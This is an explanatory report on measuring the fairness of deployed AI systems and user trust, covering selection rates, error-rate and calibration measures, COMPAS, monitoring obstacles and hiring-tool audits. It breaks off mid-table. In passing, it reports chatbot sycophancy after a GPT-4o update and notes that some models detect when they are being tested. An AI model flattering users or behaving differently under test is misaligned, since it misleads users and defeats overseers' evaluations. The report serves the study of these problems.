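# Evaluating the fairness of deployed AI systems and their effects on user trust

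## What do fairness and user trust mean for an AI system in use?

Employers use artificial intelligence to screen job applicants, banks use it to score borrowers, and public agencies use it to help decide who receives support. Hundreds of millions of people also ask chatbots about their work and lives. Evaluators of a system in use check whether it treats some groups worse than others, whether the people who depend on it are right to do so, and whether they end up better off. This work draws on computer science, employment law and psychology, and the terms these fields share cause confusion. "Fairness" has several exact definitions, and the same product can be fair under one and unfair under another. "Trust" can mean a belief, a behaviour or a quality of the machine, depending on who is using the word.

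### The model and the system around it

A model is the trained software that turns an input into an output, such as a résumé into a score or a question into an answer. A deployed system is the model in use on real people, together with the interface, the rules for acting on the output and the staff who read it. Suppose three employers license the same résumé-scoring model. One interviews everybody who scores above 50, another interviews only those above 90, and a third lets its recruiters overrule the score. An applicant's chance of an interview would depend on the employer, even though all three use the same model.

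Testing the model alone misses much of what can go wrong in a deployed system. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) points out that models now sit inside pipelines of data collection, infrastructure and later decisions, and that a failure can start in any of these. A flaw in the model can also do more harm as its output passes through the pipeline. For example, *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that speech recognition works less well for speakers of African American Vernacular English. In a laboratory test this is a gap in accuracy, but if a court uses the software for its transcripts, the errors can enter the official record and influence a ruling.

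The developer is the organisation that builds the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. Klarna, a payments company, deploys an assistant that runs on OpenAI's models, while OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT. Raman and colleagues use "providers" where others use "developers", much as the European Union's AI Act does, because a company can supply a model that it did not build. A deployer that modifies a model heavily may also take on a provider's duties under the Act. The distinction matters for evaluation because the developer knows how it built the model but often has little idea whom it will affect, while the deployer can see those people but can seldom inspect the model.

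An audit checks a system against a stated standard at a single point in time and is done by someone other than the team that built it. Monitoring is repeated measurement while the system is in use. An auditor might take last year's applicants and test whether a hiring tool passed men and women at similar rates; a monitoring team would recompute those rates every month and look into any change. NIST, the US standards agency, sorts monitoring into six categories, ranging from whether the system still works as intended to its large-scale effects on society. The field uses these terms loosely. Vadlamani and colleagues, for example, also apply "auditing" to continuous checks, including those by a company's own staff. The narrower sense is worth keeping because an outsider's audit helps people who doubt the company's word, while monitoring helps people who doubt that last year's result still holds.

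### Fairness between groups, on one table

Most statistical tests of fairness compare protected groups, meaning people who share a trait, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. Suppose 160 people apply for a job, 80 from group A and 80 from group B. A tool gives each applicant a high or low score, and the employer interviews everyone with a high score. Suppose also that someone later finds out which of the 160 could have done the job, although this almost never happens in practice.

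| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, could do the job | 30 | 15 |
| High score, could not | 10 | 5 |
| Low score, could do the job | 10 | 15 |
| Low score, could not | 30 | 45 |
| Selection rate | 40 of 80 = 50% | 20 of 80 = 25% |
| Impact ratio | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| False positive rate | 10 of 40 = 25% | 5 of 50 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 10 of 40 = 25% | 15 of 30 = 50% |
| Able, among high scorers | 30 of 40 = 75% | 15 of 20 = 75% |
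| Able, among low scorers | 10 of 40 = 25% | 15 of 60 = 25% |

The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable outcome, here an interview. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so group B's is 25% divided by 50%, or 0.5. Neither figure depends on which applicants could do the job.

One standard of fairness requires a tool to have the same error rates for both groups. A false positive is an applicant who scores high but could not do the job, and the false positive rate is the share of such applicants among everyone in the group who could not do it. A false negative is a capable applicant who scores low, and the false negative rate is the share of such applicants among everyone in the group who is capable. The invented tool falls well short of this standard: a capable applicant from group B has a one in two chance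 of missing the interview, compared with one in four for a capable applicant from group A. Who is harmed by an error depends on how the tool is used. In hiring, a false positive benefits the applicant, but in a tool that predicts crime, it marks someone as dangerous who would not have committed a crime.

Scores are calibrated across groups when the same score goes with the same chance of the predicted outcome in every group. The tool's scores meet this criterion exactly. In both groups, three in four high scorers and one in four low scorers can do the job, so a recruiter has no reason to read the score differently for A and for B. Calibration is the only fairness criterion the tool meets. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending in the US justice system. The news organisation ProPublica pointed to unequal false positive rates,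 and the developer answered with calibration.

The measures also differ in what an evaluator has to know. Selection rates can be calculated from a record of who applied, who got through and which group each person belongs to. Error rates and calibration also require knowing applicants' actual ability, which an employer normally learns only for the people it hires. A real employer's files would not show that the 25 low-scoring applicants were capable. This is probably one reason why employment practice relies so heavily on selection rates, even though they are crude.

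### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for an impact ratio comes from guidelines on hiring procedures that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other US agencies adopted in 1978. The EEOC (2024) said that enforcement agencies would generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the table, the highest rate is 50%, so the threshold is 40%. Group B would have needed 32 interviews to meet it but got 20.

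The rule was never a strict cutoff. A smaller gap could count as adverse impact if it was significant in both statistical and practical terms, and a larger one might not count if it was based on small numbers. With 80 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one in the table well under 1% of the time. If each group had only eight applicants, with four interviews for A and two for B, the impact ratio would still be 0.5, but chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 60% of the time. The clearest case of adverse impact is therefore a ratio below 0.8 that is also statistically significant, though the guidelines did not require both.

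Under the guidelines, adverse impact amounted to discrimination unless the employer had validated the procedure, for instance by showing that scores predicted job performance. If two procedures worked about equally well, the employer was supposed to use the one with less adverse impact. Agencies also looked first at the "bottom line" of the whole hiring process. Suppose the interviewers in the example hired ten people from each group. The final selection rates would be equal, and the agencies would usually have left the scoring tool alone, even though it had halved group B's chance of an interview. A model can therefore look more or less fair than the system it is part of.

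The rule lost its federal backing in 2026. In June the Justice Department issued an opinion that the guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressed employers to discriminate by race. In July OPM, the US government's personnel office, removed them from its own hiring regulations. The EEOC rescinded them in December, according to WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026), an Associated Press report. The statute behind them, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, still stands. The June opinion did not amend it or end disparate-impact claims by private plaintiffs or under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). So employers and auditors still have reason to compute the ratio, but 0.8 is not settled federal policy.

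### Changing the name and nothing else

A counterfactual test changes only a sign of identity, such as the name on an application, and checks whether the output changes. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2004 study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan ran this kind of test on human employers. Made-up applications with names like Emily or Greg received callbacks at a rate 50% higher than those with names like Lakisha or Jamal.

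### People whom a system judges and people who use one

Everything in the table presupposes a decision with a favorable and an unfavorable outcome, and an affected person who did not choose the tool. Hiring, credit and welfare systems fit that description. The recruiter or caseworker operates the system, and the applicant lives with the result, often without knowing that software was involved. Fairness here concerns how something people want is distributed, and group statistics are reasonably well suited to measuring it.

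When a woman asks a chatbot for help with her own résumé, the chatbot neither accepts nor rejects her, so there is no obvious selection rate to measure. Eloundou and colleagues, who studied ChatGPT at OpenAI, call fairness toward the person in the conversation "first-person fairness" and fairness toward people whom a system ranks "third-person fairness". They observe that the usual demand for equal selection rates makes sense only where there is a classification to make. A chatbot can be unfair in subtler ways. It might give one group less accurate answers, or it might follow a stereotype, telling Mary about nursing and John, who asked the same question, about becoming a doctor. Neither can see the other's answer, and a single pair of answers would prove little because a chatbot's replies vary from one run to the next, so the pattern shows only over many conversations.

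People also disagree about whether every difference is a fault. Names are an unreliable guide to a person's sex or race, which is a reason to ignore whatever they suggest. But some users may be better served by answers that fit their background, an argument nobody makes for credit scores.

Whether an AI system judges people or assists them depends on how it is used, so the same product can do both. A manager who pastes ten résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best three is using an assistant as a hiring tool. Ordinary help can also affect third parties. In an example from Eloundou and colleagues, Lakisha asks for help with a reference letter for Emily, who has a stake in the answer. Raman and colleagues conclude that nobody can define a fair outcome for general-purpose AI in advance, such as selection rates within 80% of each other, because the context is missing until someone deploys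 the model. They propose that developers and deployers collect and disclose information about uses and effects. This is sensible, but it leaves the hard choice of a fairness standard to whoever is closest to the use.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a user's belief or feeling that a system will serve them well when the outcome is uncertain. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust. Reliance is behaviour that an observer can record by noting whether people take the system's advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 empirical papers on people who make decisions with AI advice, and warn against inferring any of these from another. Users may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, without ever weighing its advice. They may also have to rely on a system they trust little, for instance because their employer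 insists.

Reliance on a system is good only when it is appropriate, meaning that users follow the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, 90 of them right, and two users each follow 90. The first rejects exactly the ten bad pieces and makes no mistakes. The second follows all ten bad pieces and rejects ten good ones, making ten mistakes of over-reliance and ten of under-reliance. Both have a reliance rate of 90%, so a usage log that records only acceptances would not show the difference between them. A user who accepted everything would do fairly well with this system, since 90 of the 100 pieces are good, but would not be separating good advice from bad.

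Suppose a city runs a chatbot that tells residents which benefits they can claim. It answers immediately and kindly, but it wrongly tells 100 of every 1,000 eligible residents who ask that they do not qualify. Those people never apply, never learn of the mistake, and rate the conversation highly, so they trust a system that has harmed them. Then a newspaper reports the errors and the city corrects them. The chatbot is now trustworthy and right nearly every time, but residents who remember the story distrust it, ignore its advice and leave money unclaimed. Its ratings would fall in the same month that its accuracy improved, so they would be a misleading measure of its quality.

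### Why benefit needs its own measurement

A system benefits people if they are better off with it than they would have been without it, and fairness statistics don't measure this. Suppose the employer in the table had chosen 60 people to interview by lottery. On average, both groups would have had the same selection rate and the same error rates, so the lottery would have been fairer than the tool by most of the measures. It would have failed on calibration, because a selected person would have had a 50% chance of being able to do the job in group A and a 37.5% chance in group B. The lottery would also have been much less useful to the employer, because only about 26 of the 60 people interviewed could have done the job, compared with 45 for the tool.

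An average benefit can also hide unfairness. If 200 of the 1,000 eligible residents using the city's chatbot before the correction wrote in Spanish and received 60 of the 100 wrong answers, their error rate would be 30%, against 5% for everyone else. The service might still do more good overall than the telephone line it replaced, and Spanish speakers might like it as much as anybody, since they cannot see the other group's answers. To find this out, the city would need to survey residents about what they believe, compare their outcomes with those of similar people who had no chatbot, and count wrong answers by language.

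## Why does evaluation lag behind deployment?

Organisations rarely check the AI systems they run as thoroughly as the city would have to check its benefits chatbot. The work is technically difficult, and whoever would pay for it often gains little from the results.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give the fullest list of obstacles in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for NIST. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, including one for federal staff, and drew about 200 outside experts. They put total attendance at over 250, but their figures for the three events add up to 216. They also read 87 papers and sorted excerpts and participants' remarks by theme. This method shows what specialists worry about, but not how common each problem is. More than half of the people at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers, and only about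 a quarter as deployers or distributors.

Their six categories of monitoring are functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether the service stays up), human factors (whether people get good output and can understand the system), security (whether it withstands attack and misuse), compliance (whether it follows laws and policies) and large-scale impacts (whether it promotes "human flourishing"). Fairness has no category of its own. One participant's question about how to tell whether some groups suffer more failures than others is listed under large-scale impacts.

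### What gets in the way

Rao and colleagues group the obstacles that affect every kind of monitoring under five headings: methods, visibility, pace of change, incentives and resources.

People who want to monitor a system often lack a method they trust and may not know what to count. One participant complained that every use case had its own logic for producing metrics, so the organisation could not build a shared monitoring platform. Public databases of AI incidents also each apply their own criteria. Privacy makes the choice of method harder, because looking for failures can mean reading what users wrote. Even with names removed, the timestamps and activity details in an incident report can let an outsider identify the user.

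It is hard to see how people use AI systems largely because the company that develops a model is often not the one that deploys it. The developer learns how people use its model only if the deployer records this and passes it on, and either company may have promised business customers not to share their activity logs. Employers also miss some use because staff who have an approved AI tool sometimes use a chatbot on a personal account instead.

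Evaluation also lags because products change quickly. Vendors add AI features to products a deployer already uses, and the deployer must check that it can monitor each feature and that its own policies allow it before switching it on. Human reviewers struggle to keep up as the number of users grows. A language model can grade outputs in their place, but participants were still asking how to combine its grades with human grades.

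One participant said companies need customers to ask for monitoring, since otherwise nobody will pay for the extra feature. A company that publishes an unflattering result also bears the harm itself, while most of the benefit goes to others. Oversight causes some of the delay too. A participant described waiting months for permission to run studies of users, even those exempt from full ethics review.

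Monitoring also takes computing power and skilled staff. Participants said that long tasks carried out by AI agents are especially expensive to check. One warned that an organisation with too few experts might watch the wrong things and become overconfident, which is arguably worse than knowing it has no monitoring.

Incentives probably explain more of the lag than their place on this list suggests. By about 2008, well before the current generation of AI, software companies had routine ways of checking quality throughout development and release. They watch for outages because an outage loses them money immediately, but a chatbot that serves one group of users somewhat worse than another may cost its owner nothing for years.

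### Watching users and society

Human factors had the longest list of unsolved problems of any category. They also made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues see as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them. Deployers often don't know who their users are. One participant said that the stakes change if the users are children or doctors, but finding out may require collecting personal information that a privacy policy is meant to keep deployers from collecting.

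Usage logs are of limited help because they record what people typed, and trust has to be inferred from that or measured in another way. Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying patterns in conversations with its chatbot, cannot establish for certain what a user intended by a request. Researchers who analysed WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, concluded that further work was needed to determine how far people trust the chatbot and what sort of relationship they think they have with it.

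Asking users directly is an alternative, but participants expected users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Some people never report a problem because reporting is too much trouble or they don't know that they can. Neither surveys nor reports would identify the residents whom the city's chatbot wrongly turned away, because they liked the conversation and had no idea that anything had gone wrong. Participants also asked how to monitor sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sycophancy is particularly hard to detect through satisfaction surveys because the people affected may like it.

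Incident databases work well for events, such as a data leak or a false accusation, but Rao and colleagues cite researchers who ask how they could record a harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be impossible to see in any one case. Unfairness is often this kind of harm. If a chatbot steers women toward lower-paid careers slightly more often than men, no single answer would count as an incident. Even a complete set of conversations would not show what people did afterwards. And when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run a copy, so there may be no central organisation able to monitor its use.

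### Hundreds of measures, few of them about harm

Researchers have many measures to choose from. In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 computing papers and recorded which principle each measure was meant to serve and which part of the system it examined.

| Principle | Measures | Part of the system most often examined |
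|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | Model or output (87.5%) |
| Transparency | 167 | Model or output (67.7%) |
| Privacy | 112 | Data or input (63.4%) |
| Trust | 84 | Interaction between user and output (96.4%) |
| Seven other principles together | 79 | Interaction between user and output (62.0%) |

The counts add up to more than 791 because 23 measures apply to more than one principle. Beneficence, the principle closest to whether a system benefits people, is one of the seven grouped in the bottom row. The table also shows that researchers who study fairness mostly examine models, while those who study trust mostly examine users. A deployer who used the usual measures from each field could therefore learn that a model was fair in testing and that users trusted it, but not whether the users it served worst were among those who trusted it.

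Only 213 of the measures, or 26.9%, came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, and few of the papers behind those measures discussed where to set the threshold. The four-fifths rule, whatever its faults, at least gave employers a threshold for concern. A team that sees the gap in error rates between two groups grow from four percentage points to seven also needs one, to decide whether to investigate, warn people or switch the system off.

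Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a single component to a harm that users later experienced. Only a few papers, on energy use and emissions, discussed how their measures could support monitoring over time. The researchers stopped collecting papers in February 2024 and concentrated on systems built for one application, so newer work on chatbots may do better. They also had to judge which harm each measure related to. Neither limitation seems likely to overturn such a lopsided finding.

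AIF360 and Fairlearn, the open-source toolkits that many teams use to compute fairness statistics for a model, have a similar limitation. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, points out that each evaluates the model at a single point in time. In his example, a credit model passes its fairness audit at launch, and the lender retrains it six months later. Overall accuracy holds steady while the gap between groups widens, and no alert goes off because nobody is measuring the gap.

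A team could run either toolkit every month, but it would need fresh data with each person's group recorded and someone with the authority to act on the results. Amazon already sells a tool, SageMaker Clarify, that recomputes bias statistics on a schedule and sends alerts, so a lack of software can explain only part of the lag.

### Who pays for a fairness test?

The best account of how these pressures play out inside companies is *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio, Egede and colleagues, 2022), which draws on interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. The researchers asked the teams to plan a test that would measure their product's performance separately for each demographic group. Seven teams completed both workshop sessions, held two to six weeks apart. The researchers had encouraged them to keep planning between sessions, but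 none had discussed the test again.

Teams said that market opportunity, rather than any fairness test, decided where a product went next. A manager working on text summarisation said the company was launching in many places and languages at once and "the gas pedal is to the metal". Teams also lacked demographic data because privacy rules kept them from collecting it from users. Several therefore considered testing on volunteers from their own company, although one participant admitted that these would be people who "type like us, talk like us".

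Customers came first even in the choice of what to measure. One team built a fraud detector for companies that run money-transfer platforms. Those companies chose the performance metric, and the people whose transfers the detector might wrongly flag had no part in the discussion. Several teams also said that managers wouldn't fund a test without evidence that a product treated groups differently, but the teams needed the test to get that evidence.

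Three companies are a small sample, and most of the workshop teams built language products. The researchers recruited partly through message boards about AI fairness, so the participants probably cared more about the subject than their colleagues did. If so, typical practice was worse than what the study found.

Some of this has since improved. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. In the earlier studies, fairness testing typically depended on a motivated individual or followed a public embarrassment. Since 2023, many more practitioners have described established procedures and specialist roles, and some developers now test routinely. Training and organisational support are still insufficient. Most of this evidence comes from practitioners describing their own work. Of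 the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

Other recent interviews are less encouraging. Of the 26 practitioners interviewed for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), 11 said they had no fairness techniques in place. Eleven used ordinary performance metrics as a stand-in for fairness, and only three reported explicit fairness metrics. Ordinary accuracy is a poor stand-in because it would have hidden how often the city's chatbot failed people who wrote in Spanish. In *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), people who build recommender systems at big technology companies said they spent at most a tenth of their time on fairness.

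Teams that build products on language models often begin by trying the product and judging whether the answers feel right, which practitioners in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) call "vibe checks". These checks can catch a bad answer, but someone trying the product as themselves is unlikely to notice that it works worse for other people. The practitioners also had automated tests, but found none as reliable as they wanted.

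Money and management support seem to matter most for evaluation that needs a team and a budget, such as audits. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of product managers, found that organisational incentives were most strongly associated with this kind of work, and less so with cheap steps that one person can take, such as asking questions about the data. This is a correlation, but it fits what the teams told Madaio and colleagues about funding.

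Public reporting follows a similar pattern. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 later sources, from 0 to 3 on how much detail they gave about bias, privacy and five other social impacts. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64. This probably overstates the gap, because the researchers found the outside studies by searching for each topic, while a developer's report could score zero on a topic it never mentioned.

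The decline in reporting within individual companies is harder to dismiss. Meta, for example, reported on bias in some detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for the most recent one in the sample. The decline across the industry is uneven, with an average bias score of 0.32 for models released in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.09 for those released in the third. Companies may also test for bias without publishing the results, but one developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same developer said that bias was not a priority and, given the political climate, was something "we downplay". Another interviewee said that companies report nothing about environmental impact because it has become a "touchy subject".

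### The case for releasing first

Developers make a serious argument that release reveals problems no laboratory test would find, and Rao and colleagues accept much of it. The same model can give different answers to the same question, users do things that testers don't anticipate, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Problems reported after release include the sycophantic answers that followed OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

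Deployment can reveal faults that testing misses simply because a deployed system is used far more. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in every 10,000 conversations. A test of 1,000 conversations would miss the fault about nine times in ten, while a service with a million conversations a day would produce about 100 such answers daily. Delaying a release can also do harm. A manager in the study by Madaio and colleagues worried that speakers of less profitable languages would fall further behind if they got a useful feature two years late.

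All this is a good reason to measure systems in use, but a much weaker excuse for releasing them without measurement. The 100 people who receive a dangerous answer each day cannot see one another's conversations, and some won't realise the answer was dangerous. Unless someone collects and checks the answers, releasing a system at scale mainly produces more harm.

Many fairness problems are also predictable enough to look for in advance. An employer can run a hiring tool on last year's applicants and compare selection rates across groups before using it on new applicants. A member of one text-prediction team, who had no test results, told Madaio and colleagues that poor service would probably harm speakers of African American English more than speakers of British English.

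The argument for releasing a system before evaluating it is strongest for a low-stakes assistant that people choose to use and can easily abandon, especially if the developer starts with a small group and decides in advance what would make them halt the release. The argument is weakest when the system judges people who never agreed to take part. In either case, some evidence can only be collected after release. Before launch, the city could not have known how many residents would claim benefits because of its chatbot, but it could have asked the chatbot the same few hundred questions in English and in Spanish.

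## Why can two sound audits of the same system reach opposite verdicts?

Two competent auditors may reach opposite verdicts on the same system without either making a mistake, because choices they make before calculating anything can each turn a pass into a fail. They choose a measure of fairness, decide whether to pool results from different jobs or places, and decide whether to accept or question the outcome that the system predicts.

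### The dispute over COMPAS

The COMPAS tool scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of people in Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor offences.

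| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 5 or more, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Score of 5 or more, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Score below 5, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Score below 5, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those scoring 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

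ProPublica based its case on error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a score of 5 or more. Northpointe, the developer, which later became equivant, looked instead at how many high-scoring defendants were arrested again. The rates were similar, at 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. Both sets of figures come from ProPublica's own table, so the two sides mostly disagreed about which figures mattered.

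Northpointe's defence relied on predictive parity, which requires people scoring above a cutoff to be equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group. It is usually described as calibration, which requires this at every score. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) found that COMPAS roughly met both standards by race, but that its error rates differed between racial groups across the whole range of cutoffs. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, the ratio between the groups' false positive rates rose to about three to one. Vadlamani and colleagues later used an auditing tool to confirm both sides' claims, each under its own definition of fairness.

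ProPublica did make one mistake. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), its dataset contained too many reoffenders, which put the overall reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The error also raised the share of high scorers who reoffended, the figure Northpointe relied on. ProPublica's main finding still held, because the error hardly affected the false positive rates, which depend only on people who did not reoffend.

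### Why the two measures could not both come out equal

Simple arithmetic connects the two sides' figures. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk, or 100% minus the false negative rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend. FPR is the false positive rate.

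In a group of N people, the tool correctly labels N × p × TPR of them high risk. For each of these there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people with the same label who don't reoffend, so multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by N × (1 − p), the number of people who don't reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose a tool for predicting reoffending has a PPV and a TPR of 0.7 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend, and the tool labels 350 of them high risk. Since those 350 are 70% of everyone it labels high risk, it also wrongly labels 150 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, or 30%. In the second group the base rate is 20%. The tool correctly labels 140 of the 200 reoffenders and wrongly labels 60 of the other 800 people, or 7.5%. It finds the same share of reoffenders in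 both groups, and its high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both, but someone who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get the label in the first group.

The same formula explains much of the COMPAS result. The tool's false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. If its PPV and TPR for white defendants had been the same as for Black defendants, the rate for white defendants would have been 27%. The difference in arrest rates therefore accounts for most of the gap.

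Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a parallel result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A score is calibrated if, in each group, 30% of people who score 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Each group's average score then equals its base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. Let x be the average score of people who don't reoffend and y the average score of people who do, and suppose both are the same in each group. If the base rates are 50% and 20%, then 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. A calibrated score can therefore have the same x and the same y in both groups only if their base rates are equal or the tool never errs.

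### What the impossibility result leaves open

The result does not show that a gap as large as the one in COMPAS was unavoidable. In the example with base rates of 50% and 20%, raising PPV and TPR to 0.9 would cut the false positive rates to 10% and 2.5%. The ratio would still be four to one, but the gap would shrink from 22.5 percentage points to 7.5. A developer who cites the theorem to defend a tool still has to explain why the tool is not more accurate.

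Using a separate cutoff for each group can also equalise error rates, but two people with the same score may then get different labels because of their group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a simulation of 20,000 people in two groups, with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which no single cutoff closed the gap in error rates. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed in 2021 that, under certain conditions, the score can stay calibrated while the decisions have equal error rates.

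The theorem takes base rates as given, but they may depend on the classifier. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who choose whether to comply with a rule partly based on how the classifier will treat them. It proves that, in this model, some classifier can achieve both equal error rates and predictive parity, even if the groups differ in other ways. The proof doesn't show that any court has such a classifier.

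Adding more measures to an audit does not settle the matter either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that passing a finite list of fairness tests can never certify that a model is fair. Each test compares the groups in one respect, and if their data differ at all, they differ in some respect that the list misses. In practice, though, the remaining difference may be one that nobody would call unfair. The paper also shows that approximate fairness is achievable, though it reduces predictive power more when the groups' base rates are further apart.

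An audit's verdict depends on which groups it compares as well as which measure it uses. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. An auditor using a measure like Northpointe's could therefore find the tool fair by race but unfair by sex. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

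Chouldechova points out that fairness is an ethical concept that no statistic can define, so the choice has to depend on what happens to people who get the label. She considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants the longest permitted sentence and everyone else the shortest. If those sentences were a year apart, ProPublica's false positive rates would mean that, among defendants who were not going to reoffend, Black defendants served about two and a half months longer on average than white defendants. If a high score brought extra support instead, the same people would get more help than they needed.

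*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* contains a sensible rule of thumb for choosing a fairness measure. Equal false positive rates matter most for detention, where a false positive means someone is locked up needlessly. Equal false negative rates may matter more for a screening test that only leads to a second look. Calibration is essential for a clinical score that a doctor reads against one threshold for all patients. By this rule, ProPublica had the better measure for pretrial release decisions, which were Broward County's main use of COMPAS. Calibration would still matter to a judge who needs a score of 7 to mean the same thing for everyone.

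### One hiring vendor, 1,746 positions

An auditor who has chosen a measure must still decide which results to combine. The best evidence on this comes from pymetrics, a company whose software recommends job applicants based on how they play online games. One game involves popping balloons and measures appetite for risk. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The software recommends about 58% of applicants. A recommendation only gets an applicant into the pool that recruiters consider, and recruiters are unlikely to look at the rest.

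For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained Pymetrics's records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering 4,197,168 applications by about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but had no veto over what they published.

When the researchers pooled all the positions, the vendor passed. Its models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest impact ratio was 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. The researchers then tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

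| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants received 25.9% of all applications from Black people. If Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

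The correction in the last column accounts for multiple testing. When there is no real difference, a test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm about one time in twenty, so 772 such tests would produce about 39 false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the results from strongest to weakest and sets a stricter standard the more tests there are. With 100 tests, the result ranked tenth would normally need a probability of 0.5% or less of arising by chance, instead of 5%. The procedure aims to ensure that, on average, no more than 5% of the results it accepts as significant are false alarms.

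The correction removed 54 positions from the count for Black applicants, but it did not show that those positions were free of adverse impact. An auditor hired to check just one of them would run a single test, need no correction, and report adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the uncorrected figures may be just as relevant to enforcement, since an agency can investigate one employer at a time.

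Missing data on race adds more uncertainty. Employers decide whether pymetrics may ask about race, and only 40.2% of applicants reported theirs. The researchers did not infer the rest, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had answered. The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, fewer than half of the total. They expect complete data to reveal more adverse impact. The number of affected positions would probably rise, but the percentage could rise or fall, because applicants who report their race may differ from those who don't.

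### How averages hide a skewed job

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, illustrates the problem with a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work and rarely for finance. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lowest impact ratio |
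|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Finance job | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both together | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.0 |

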